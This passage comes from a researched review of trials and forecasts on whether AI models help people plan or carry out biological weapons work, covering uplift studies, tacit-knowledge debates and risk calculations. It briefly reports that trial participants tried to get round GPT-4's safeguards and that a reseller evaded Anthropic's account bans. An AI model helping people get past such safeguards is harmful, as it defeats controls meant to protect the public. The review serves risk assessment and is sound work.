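Amazon's trial was the largest, with 527 participants. It found a material benefit only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive substances. A benefit counted as material only if it appeared both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. When discussing the radiological result, Gupta and colleagues describe a significant gain only for people who wrote new plans, so it isn't clear how well the result met the requirement for revised plans.

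The researchers were least worried about biology. Of the 139 participants in the biology part, 49 wrote a plan with the model from the start, and the researchers compared these plans with 90 written using only a search engine. A comparison of this size can detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, or a somewhat larger one after correcting for multiple tests. The finding of no benefit is therefore much better evidence than RAND's was, at least against a large effect.

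However, the trial tested only one model, which Amazon did not name. The model seems to have been weaker in biology than in other fields. Experts judged its instruction to be expert-level in 19% of biology cases, compared with 69% in chemistry. A trial of a model that is mediocre at biology can't contradict Anthropic's results with Claude. Participants also had only six hours to write a plan from scratch, which may have been too short for a difference to appear.

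Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the smallest of the recent trials. Beam is an *open-weight model*, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own computers. To find out whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from open-weight models already available, Reflection AI compared it with one of them, Kimi K3. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan a piece of dangerous laboratory work using only the model they were assigned.

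The ten people who used Kimi K3 scored 6.6 points on average, and the ten who used Beam scored 0.4. But eight of the Kimi users and nine of the Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total, and the other nine averaged about 1.1.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group with only the internet. If people with only a search engine would all have scored zero too, then Kimi K3 helped at least one person, who scored 56, a great deal. An average hides this, and exceptional results matter more than typical ones if the concern is that even one person will succeed. But the person who scored 56 may have been good enough at research to do as well without a model.

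### The trials side by side

The table lists the trials roughly in order of publication. Unless it states otherwise, the comparison group had the internet without a model.

| Trial | Participants | Model | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 15 teams | Two unnamed models from 2023 | No significant difference | Only four internet-only teams |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | GPT-4 | Accuracy up 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, on a scale from 1 to 10; not significant | Able to detect only very large effects |
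| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Claude 3 | No significant difference | Ten people per group on average |
| Esvelt, 2025 | Biologists with graduate training | Language models | Slightly worse with models; not significant | Small, and about a single subject |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 people per group | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2.53 and 1.70 times the internet-only score | Very small groups, no significance test |
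| Anthropic, 2025 | PhD-level biologists | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 times the internet-only score | The developer tested its own model |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Several models from 2025 | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17%; significant | Ten people gave most of the answers |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 PhD-level biologists | Claude Mythos Preview | Average score 0.64, compared with 0.37; significant | The developer tested its own model |
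| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 novices, 139 of them in biology | An unreleased Amazon model | No material benefit in biology | One model, apparently weak in biology |
| Reflection AI, 2026 | 20 novices | Beam and Kimi K3, compared with each other | Average scores of 0.4 and 6.6; both medians zero | No internet-only group |

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that models improved. No trial that used a model from 2023 had a significant result, and the significant results in biology all came later. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, Opus 4 also raised scores more than the smaller Sonnet 4 did on the same task, which suggests that better models help more. But nobody has run the same trial design on both old and new models, and the designs changed along with the models. Amazon's biology result also shows that using a recent model doesn't guarantee a benefit.

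Refusals explain some of the rest. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered everything, while the students had the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The students also spent a fair amount of time trying to get round the safeguards. The experts' accuracy rose by more than three times as much as the students', but the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of using a model that refused less. People sometimes cite it as evidence that experts gain more from AI than students do, which may well be true, but the study doesn't establish it.

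The same problem affects the comparison of Beam with Kimi K3. Beam scored 61% and Kimi K3 scored 60% on a test of knowledge about human pathogens. On a separate test of 398 high-risk requests, Beam refused 64.6% and Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. People with Beam may have scored lower because it refused to help, rather than because it had less knowledge. That difference would still matter for an ordinary user, but it would be less reassuring in a model that people can download and modify.

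Zhang and colleagues report that safeguards hardly hindered their participants. In their summary, they write that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information. In the body of the paper, however, this figure is the share who gave no indication of difficulty in their written answers, which is weaker evidence than participants saying it was easy. A quarter of the participants with models mentioned a refusal at some point.

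The tasks also left very different amounts of room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues used questions so hard that novices with a search engine got about one in twenty right, and several of the tests gave credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. RAND asked for a whole plan and gave each team up to 240 hours to write it. A team with that much time can find a lot with a search engine, so a model may have less to add. OpenAI's participants spent only 20 to 30 minutes on each task, which should have favoured the model if its main benefit was speed, but GPT-4 did not save them time.

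Estimates of danger can depend on who grades the plans. Gupta and colleagues asked experts to estimate the chance that a biology plan made with the model would get as far as releasing its agent. For the same plans, scientific experts gave an average of 7% and security experts 25%. A company that hired only security experts would therefore get an estimate more than three times as high as one that hired only scientific experts.

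Part of the disagreement comes from the way researchers express their results, which means the headline numbers are not directly comparable. Anthropic's "2.53 times" for Opus 4 was a gain of about 38 percentage points, and the Mythos Preview result was a gain of 27 points. The "4.16 times" from Scale AI and SecureBio looks like the largest effect, but it was a gain of about 12 points from a very low starting point. OpenAI's statistically insignificant gain of 0.88 points for experts was almost 10% of the range of its scale, just below the threshold Amazon later set for a material benefit. A ratio is more useful for thinking about how many more people might succeed at something rare, while a difference in points is more useful for judging how good their work became.

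### Finding information or reasoning about it

The claim in the 2025 safety report was about *finding* information, but in almost all of these trials, participants received a single score for a task that also required them to understand the material, decide what to do with it and write it up. A higher score shows that the model helped with at least one of these steps, but not that it found anything the participants couldn't have found themselves.

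OpenAI came closest to testing this directly in 2024. Its graders scored how innovative each answer was, partly to see whether GPT-4 gave people access to information that had been hard to find. Innovation scores were low with or without the model. OpenAI suggested that participants may have relied on well-known methods because those were good enough. If so, they had no reason to look for obscure information. Their search histories also showed that dangerous information was easier to find than OpenAI had expected. People with GPT-4 opened fewer web pages, so the model replaced some of their searching but gave them little that they couldn't have found by searching. However, GPT-4 could not browse in this study and could offer only what it recalled from training, so a model that can search may find more.

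Esvelt's trial depended more on reasoning than on looking things up. He asked biologists to predict the consequences of something unfamiliar, and models didn't help them.

The most suggestive evidence comes from a long virology exercise, the one task in the study by Zhang and colleagues on which models didn't help novices. The researchers gave all participants the key scientific paper at the start. Those without models scored 58.2% and those with them scored 53.4%, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed the models' advantage by turning a search problem into a reading problem. If they are right, models helped novices on the other tasks in good part by helping them find the right source. When the models did the exercise alone, with web access but without the paper, they consistently found suitable literature.

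This was an accidental result of how one task was designed, and it was not a test of the idea. About 15 people did the exercise, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The task was also unusually sensitive, and when the researchers tested four models on it without human participants, two refused most or all of the questions, so participants may have got less help than usual. The participants' backgrounds are a less likely explanation, because models helped people with similar backgrounds raise their average score on another computer task from 16.7% to 77.8%.

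In the same study, Zhang and colleagues suggest that catching errors may explain the gains better than gathering information does. They used language models to classify what participants had written, and found that people with access to models corrected major errors more often. The estimated difference is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 6 to 67 percentage points. Only 12% of participants rated spotting errors as the most useful kind of help, compared with 35% for explaining concepts and 25% for finding information. Participants may have misjudged what helped them, but the language models' classifications aren't obviously more reliable.

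A trial with four groups could show whether a chatbot helps people find documents or use them. In the clock repair example, one group of amateurs would have a search engine, and another would have a search engine and a chatbot. Two more groups would have the same tools plus a folder of every document the repair requires. Suppose the chatbot raises the success rate from 20% to 40% among people without the folder. If the rate stays at 45% among people with the folder, the chatbot helped by finding the documents. If it rises from 45% to 65%, the chatbot helped people understand and apply what they read. Real results would probably fall between these two, and measuring how much each kind of help contributed would take more participants than any of the biology trials here had.

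None of the ten trials used this design. Using it for dangerous biology would be a problem because the researchers would have to assemble the folder and hand it to strangers. Harmless questions about equally obscure papers would avoid that problem. The LitQA2 questions would be a reasonable place to start because their source papers are all known.

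## Whether information is the main obstacle

People in the written trials only had to produce a good answer or plan. Whether a better plan brings anyone closer to a weapon depends on why people who try usually fail. A model that explains what others already know removes the main barrier if people fail because they can't find or understand that information. But if they lack the skill, materials, equipment, organisation or time, the model may only make them fail sooner.

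### What written instructions leave out

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley, who recorded the oral histories of Cold War programmes, argues for the importance of skill and organisation. She writes that since the 1980s people have expected each new biological technology to let the untrained do what once took specialists. She thinks they repeatedly mistake access to a document for the ability to do what it describes.

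Her main example comes from the Soviet Union, where a Russian institute designed two weapons and passed them to other facilities for production. The staff there received extensive protocols and samples but could not make either weapon without the designers' help on site. One of the weapons took five years. A team from the institute had to work alongside the local staff to fill the gaps in their knowledge, and adapting the work to the new site took three additional years of experiments. Even then, the result differed from the original design. The local staff had better written information than an outsider could hope to get from a search engine or a chatbot, and they worked in a state-funded laboratory.

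According to Ouagrham-Gormley, the missing know-how went beyond a few unwritten tips. Some know-how belongs to one person, who may not be aware of it, like a cook who always lets the pan cool for a moment and would never think to put that in the recipe. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team splits up. An organisation's habits also affect whether people pass on what they learn. No one person can have all of this, which is a problem for a lone attacker and for a group that relies on one recruited specialist.

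Secrecy makes learning harder. Ouagrham-Gormley writes that most covert programmes start with little relevant expertise and tend to organise themselves to avoid detection in ways that stop people from learning from one another. She cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that even the prospect of an inspection or police visit can make a programme stop work, move its equipment and perhaps destroy its documents. An attacker therefore needs a long time undisturbed, which no AI model can provide.

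Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University applies a similar argument to governments that want to use AI to detect weapons programmes. She argues that AI systems work with what people can count or write down, so they can't assess the tacit side of weapons work, which mattered in past programmes run by states and other groups. She accepts that AI could become a concern for weapons development, but thinks this possibility "remains distant".

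According to a podcast summary published by George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley sees acquiring the necessary knowledge as the obstacle, because scientists pass much of it on by working together. People therefore misrepresent this school of thought when they summarise it as "knowledge is not the barrier". Peppin and colleagues put more weight on materials and equipment. The difference matters for AI because a chatbot might be able to teach but can't supply a laboratory.

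This history is an imperfect guide to the present. Nobody in those programmes had a language model to consult, and a state that wants a reliable weapon in quantity needs far more organisation than a small group with a cruder aim. The Soviet staff also succeeded once people who understood the work came to help, so the missing knowledge could be passed on. Such visitors help partly by answering questions and diagnosing problems, and models have become much better at both.

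### Whether a model can coach

This reply rests on Brent and McKelvey's theory that people can put much of a supposedly tacit skill into words. The UK AI Security Institute has published some evidence for it. In its tests, models overtook human experts at written laboratory troubleshooting in mid-2024, and in mid-2025 at questions that came with images of the sort a beginner might photograph and ask about. The institute also found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol compared with non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), though this is still a written task.

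The institute reports that in its internal studies, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This is its most relevant claim and its least documented. The institute gives no figures and doesn't say how novices without a model did. The link between heavier use and success is also hard to interpret, because persistent people probably both ask more questions and finish more work.

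Other developers are trying to build AI systems that can watch scientists work and coach them. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes one such system, LabOS. After junior scientists trained with it for a week, its developer, a professor named Cong, could not tell their results in one experiment from those of experts. To know how much the goggles contributed, he would need to compare them with equally junior scientists who had spent the week with an ordinary teacher. But if the claim holds up, it weakens the argument that people can learn such skills only by working beside someone who has them.

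Machines may also take over some of the hands-on work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a two-armed robot, directed by AI models, that carried out a routine laboratory procedure about as well as people do by hand. But according to the podcast summary, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools demand new expertise to solve the problems they create. For example, someone using a computer-controlled lathe no longer needs a steady hand but must know how to program it and what to do when it jams.

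Ouagrham-Gormley argues that beginners can't spot a model's errors, and that even perfect advice is only more written information, which doesn't give anyone laboratory skill. But a driving instructor's advice is also only words, and learners still improve faster with an instructor than without one because they practise between pieces of advice. Researchers have to measure in a laboratory how much faster a beginner improves with a model.

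### The trial with 153 novices

The largest laboratory trial so far is the eight-week study by Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts. Participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together simulate the work of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but no teacher and no instructions beyond the goal of each task. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. Scientists then tested what the participants had made, without knowing who had used an AI model.

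The main measure was how many people completed all three tasks the researchers considered essential. Before the trial, the researchers made assumptions about that number, and a survey asked specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) what they expected.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
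| Average forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Both groups did much worse than expected, and the group with models did slightly worse than the group without. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the present risk somewhat.

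The trial is weak evidence about the ratio between the two groups' success rates. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The researchers had planned for models to roughly double the success rate, and the result doesn't rule that out. The trial is much better evidence about how often novices succeed at all. Four of 77 people succeeded, and a standard calculation from those numbers gives an upper limit of about 13% for the true success rate among novices like these. That is well below the 27% that the forecasters expected, and further still below 40%.

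### What the pooled estimate means

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. Their statistical model assumes that people differ in skill, that tasks differ in difficulty, and that the benefit of having AI varies from task to task around an average. This lets them use each task's result to help estimate the benefit on the others. They estimate that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If their assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies in that range and an 85.5% chance that it is above 1, which would mean that AI helps.

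The 1.42 estimate is for a single typical task, not a whole project. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Hong and colleagues call the benefit modest, which fairly describes the central estimates. But the intervals also allow for no benefit, a somewhat lower success rate, or a success rate that more than doubles.

People with models also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models did better on 21 of them. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the figure as 16 out of 17.) The steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already passed the first five. A small early lead can therefore show up again at every later step, so 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than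 it seems. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps estimates an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

### What stopped the novices

All 153 participants had the internet, a laboratory and the right materials, but 144 of them did not complete the core tasks. This is the best direct evidence that making information available isn't enough for most people, at least within eight weeks. However, those 144 may have lacked some of the information they needed as well as hands-on skill.

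The details fit the tacit-knowledge argument rather badly. Specialists had expected one task to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without models managed it. AI also seemed to help most with this task. Among people who attended nearly every session, those with models did significantly better on it. Another task depended on exact details that can be written down, but the models often got them wrong, and the group with models did slightly worse. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

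One significant result among several tests may be due to chance, and participants chose which tasks to spend their time on. Still, some of these novices failed because they received bad information, and a more accurate model could fix that without improving anyone's manual skill. The trial therefore doesn't show how much of the barrier is a lack of skill.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Videos evidently convey some of what a written description can't, and they are already free to everyone. Over the weeks, people without AI models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models came to think less of the help they were getting.

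The conditions of the trial could make its results misleading in either direction. Participants had easier work than an attacker would, because they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or stay hidden, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But they had only 156 hours in the laboratory and weren't allowed to study at home. Many also underused the models, and four in ten never uploaded an image. However, participants who used the models more did not do detectably better on the one task for which the researchers could test this. That seems to conflict with the UK institute's finding, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real link.

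The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, was one of the funders. Funders advised on the design and sat on the advisory board, but had no authority over how the researchers ran the study. Vogel and Jens Kuhn, the bioweapons expert who reviewed some of the New York Times transcripts, were also on the board.

Zhang and colleagues published a very different result in the same month, finding that models made novices about three and a half times as accurate on written and computer tasks. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia author, calls the two studies the most rigorous empirical tests of the risk yet. Both studies used similar models from 2025, so the age of the models can't explain much of the difference. The contrast supports the view that models help more with answers than with laboratory work, although the studies also differed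 in their participants, tasks and measures of success.

### The pilot at Los Alamos

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Ethan Romero-Severson and three colleagues report a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1, the model behind the claim in the 2025 safety report. The researchers encouraged those five to use its "deep research" mode.

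On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed the procedure, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a lead at least this large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group had succeeded. The internet-only group's total is unclear. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one more person succeeded, which would make two, but then give the total as three. A figure caption reproduced in *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) also fits a total of three, because it puts the o1 group ahead by one person.

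Even a clear gap would have been hard to interpret, because an expert helped anyone who got stuck. For people with o1, this could mean help writing a better prompt. The trial therefore measured what novices can do with either a model or the internet when an expert is nearby, while the worry about AI is that it might replace the expert.

The pilot is more useful as a record of how AI advice fails in practice. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could take video and audio repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Text answers from o1 largely solved that problem, but people complained that the answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed the work down.

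Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that hardly anyone in the comparison group can complete, because there is little room for a model to help if most people succeed without it. They concluded that their own task was too easy, at least with an expert helping. Hong and colleagues used a sequence of tasks so hard that almost nobody finished it, with or without AI. A more informative trial would need a task of intermediate difficulty, and finding one takes a lot of pilot work.

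### Who gains most

Chan and colleagues also think that people with some training may gain more than complete beginners, partly because trained people can ask more precise questions. Experts could use a model to move into an unfamiliar neighbouring field, while specialists working in their own field would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much participants benefited from AI, but this is a weak test of the view because nearly all of them had very little experience.

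People's resources matter as much as their knowledge. Chan and colleagues point out that lone actors would still have to do the physical work themselves. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can do more with the same advice. A job at a legitimate laboratory can provide the materials, the equipment and a plausible reason to use them. For an insider there, missing knowledge may be one of the few obstacles left, or the insider may already know what a model could tell them.

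States already have specialists and laboratories, so they probably gain relatively little from AI. Chan and colleagues argue that even a small improvement could matter more for them, because they have the means to act on it. The Soviet example suggests a limit to this argument, because staff there needed their colleagues' unwritten know-how, which a model trained on public text would not have. A state could train a model on its internal records, but those would leave out the same know-how that the protocols did. Technical ability also may not decide whether a state wants such weapons. Cross and Carus (2025) weigh it against other considerations, including military usefulness and bureaucratic factors.

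Much of the disagreement about who gains most comes from confusing how much a person improves with how close the improvement brings them to success. Suppose that one in 10,000 beginners who try to build a pipe organ finishes it, and that a model raises this to three in 10,000. Suppose also that 30% of trained organ builders who try finish, and that the model raises this to 36%. The beginners' success rate triples, while the builders' rises by only a fifth. But the model adds six organs for every 100 builders and two for every 10,000 beginners. There would have to be 300 beginners trying for every builder before the model added as many organs among beginners as among builders.

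A trial with novices can therefore show a large relative gain even when almost none of them come close to succeeding. If AI does enable someone to do something new and dangerous, the first such person will probably be someone who could nearly do it already, so trials with novices would detect the change late.

By mid-2026, no published laboratory trial had compared trained biologists working with and without an AI model, and none seems to have tested any group with a model released in 2026. The evidence that experts benefit comes from written tasks, such as Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists. OpenAI had announced that its work with Los Alamos would test both experts and novices, but all ten participants in the published pilot study were novices.

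Righetti expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research closer to real weapons needs stricter oversight. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. AI companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, independently of releases, and using them to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted.

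## From test results to an estimate of risk

A test score measures how well a model, or a person using one, does on a set of tasks. Risk depends on how often something harmful is likely to happen and how bad it would be. Estimating risk from a score therefore requires assumptions about who would try to cause harm, what usually stops them and how much damage they would do if they succeeded. Peppin and colleagues argue that any claim that AI increases biological risk needs both a robust test and a sound *threat model*, an account of how the harm would come about.

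### A simple calculation

The simplest threat model multiplies three numbers:

expected successes = attempts × chance of having adequate information × chance of success given that information.

Suppose people make ten attempts a year at a very difficult project. Each attempt has a 0.20 chance of starting from adequate information, and an attempt that starts with it has a 0.01 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years on average. If a model raises the chance of starting from adequate information to 0.40, the expected number doubles to 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years.

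The risk has doubled, but it has risen by only 0.02 successes a year. People tend to quote whichever of these figures suits their argument. Over ten years, the chance of at least one success rises from about 18% to about 33%. How much this increase matters depends on how much harm each success would do. If each would kill a million people, the extra 0.02 successes a year would mean 20,000 more expected deaths a year.

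Trial results are hard to use in this formula because its second factor is the share of attempts with good enough information, while most of the written trials report an average score. Suppose the project needs a plan that scores 90 out of 100, and a model raises everybody's plan from 40 to 65. The average has risen by more than half, but no plan is adequate. If everybody had started at 85, a gain of five points would have made every plan adequate.

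The calculation also changed only one of the three factors, but a real model might affect all of them. The table shows a few possibilities, all with invented numbers.

| What the model changes | Attempts a year | Chance of adequate information | Chance of success given that | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| More people have adequate information | 10 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
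| The same, and more people try | 15 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| The same as the second row, and it helps with practical work | 10 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| The same as the second row, but the newly informed are less able | 10 | 0.40 | 0.0055 | 0.022 |

People may be more willing to try something if they think a model will help them, even if they are wrong. A model that gave beginners false confidence would raise the number of attempts and lower the chance that each one succeeds, so the number of successful attempts could rise or fall.

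In the last row, the factors aren't independent. The 20% who found the information without a model may also be the most capable, with a 0.01 chance of success. If those who needed a model to find it have only a 0.001 chance, doubling the number of informed people raises the expected number of successes by just a tenth. The formula is still correct, but the third number has to change along with the second.

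### GovAI's estimate for lone attackers

One way to handle such differences is to estimate the risk separately for each kind of person. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. He considers only individuals and groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and only attacks that start an epidemic killing more than 10,000 people. He divides people into three categories by education. For each, he estimates how many people there are, what share could succeed at the technical work without being stopped, and how many would try in a given year. He then multiplies these estimates by the chance that an attempt would start an epidemic and by the likely number of deaths.

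He bases the numbers on past attacks, comparable events in other fields, interviews and forecasts, but he acknowledges that many of the numbers ultimately depend on judgement.

Righetti then asks how the risk would change if AI passed two tests. In a laboratory trial, AI would have to raise the share of science graduates who complete a demanding task by ten percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. In a planning exercise, people using AI would have to produce plans that a panel of judges rates satisfactory on RAND's nine-point scale. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed his work and gave their own estimates. The table shows central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

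| | At present | If AI passed both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| The same, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| The same, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

(GovAI's online abstract gives 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's own conclusion. In the full report those are the reviewers' figures.)

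Numbers like the 1.0% describe a hypothetical future in which AI has passed both tests and nobody has added further safeguards, though people sometimes quote them as the present danger. The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices fell far short of showing a ten-point gain, but its participants were not the ones Righetti specifies, and models have improved since.

The ranges are very wide. The top of his range for the AI scenario is more than 80 times the bottom, and the bottom is the same as his central estimate for the present. But the same uncertain guesses, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, go into both columns, so if one figure is too high, the other probably is too. The sevenfold increase is therefore less sensitive to those guesses than either figure is, and the overlap doesn't imply that AI might make no difference in his scenario.

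But the increase depends on other assumptions, including that people without a biology PhD would be twice as likely to try if AI improved their chances of success. By Righetti's central figures, dropping this assumption would cut the annual chance in the AI scenario by about two-fifths. No trial has measured this effect, and it is hard to see how one could. Ability and willingness also interact strongly in his calculations. If he raises only the laboratory success rate of people with science degrees, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If he raises only the share of them who would try, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. Raising both gives more than 100,000.

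His term "expected deaths" is also easy to misread, because the 2,000 a year in the table is the median of many simulated runs, not the average. Multiplying his 0.15% by his central figure of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 a year, nearly twice as many. A few extremely bad runs pull the average well above the median, and somebody deciding how much to spend on prevention would usually want the average.

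The reviewers' broad agreement with Righetti is weaker support for his estimates than it seems, because all eleven read a draft with his figures and reasoning before giving their own. He deliberately picked specialists whose published work showed different views, but he accepts that reading the draft may have anchored them. The reviewers' ranges in the table also understate how much they disagreed with one another. Each end of a range is the median of the reviewers' answers, so one very worried or very relaxed reviewer would hardly affect it.

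The difference between Righetti's figures and the reviewers' is modest, but it could determine whether a company places the risk above or below its own threshold. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, which he says would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. The reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 additional deaths, worth roughly $50 billion by the same method. Neither dollar figure includes other economic damage.

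In a more severe scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. Expected deaths rise to about 50,000 a year, though the annual chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%. Most of the additional deaths come from assuming that the epidemic would be worse. A test of whether AI helps people complete an existing task would not measure that increase in severity.

### What forecasters expect

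The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The institute asked them to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test.

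OpenAI's o3 had already matched a group of top virologists on that test by April 2025, although most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, their answers imply that the median specialist should have moved to 1.5% immediately. But an answer to an "if" question doesn't isolate the effect of the condition. Somebody who learns that AI passed a difficult virology test years early also learns that AI is advancing faster than they thought, and may raise their estimate for that reason. Some respondents may also have imagined a model that could do most of what a virologist does, although the test covers only troubleshooting.

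The institute also asked specialists how safeguards would change the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a demanding virology task. It fell to 0.4% with stronger protections on models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic genetic material. The lower figure depends on the specialists' opinions of how well these measures would work, and nobody had tested the measures together.

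These figures are not directly comparable with GovAI's, which cover only small groups and include much smaller epidemics. The two sets of figures are also not independent. Righetti co-authored the full study, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, and chose his five superforecasters from people who had given good answers in it.

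The institute later used the laboratory trial with 153 novices to see how forecasters respond to a real result. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the result and 65 of them again afterwards (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). After learning how little AI had helped, 26 people lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

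They also asked how the forecasts would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models produced different results. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the median forecast was 0.7%. If half of those with AI succeeded, it was 1.3%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success therefore only about doubled the forecast risk. These medians lie close to a straight line, which would put the risk at about 0.2% even if no novice ever succeeded. If that reading is right, forecasters think most of the present risk comes from sources other than novices. The question included accidental releases from laboratories, which don't depend on whether novices succeed with AI.

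Individual estimates varied widely around the median. Before the result, a quarter of the 77 respondents put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Knowing a lot of biology didn't obviously help people predict the trial. The median virologist expected 40% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but only about 5% did. With only 17 virologists, the gap between the groups could be partly chance. Still, the two surveys give reason to be cautious about relying on expert forecasts, since people underestimated how soon models would do well on a written test in one and overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory in the other.

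Simpler polls are even harder to turn into a risk estimate. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. In it, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the chance that somebody will develop a biological weapon, or will within the next two or three years. This figure doesn't show whether they think the risk has gone up by a tenth or tenfold, and it combines people who think the increase has already happened with people who think it is coming.

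### Anthropic's five cases

All these estimates rely on guesses about who would try. AI companies can see some of what people do with their models, so their records might help replace those guesses with evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries involved.

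In the first case, a service resold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, at civilian and military institutions. Anthropic's filters had blocked the exchanges that led to the investigation. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. In the second, a researcher outside the United States used some of Anthropic's weaker models for several weeks, and Anthropic judged that the models had given limited, mainly clerical help. In the third, a customer of another reseller had links to a state-associated laboratory for infectious diseases. The last two cases involved researchers in state-supported programmes whose projects had largely medical aims. The filters mostly let that work through, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

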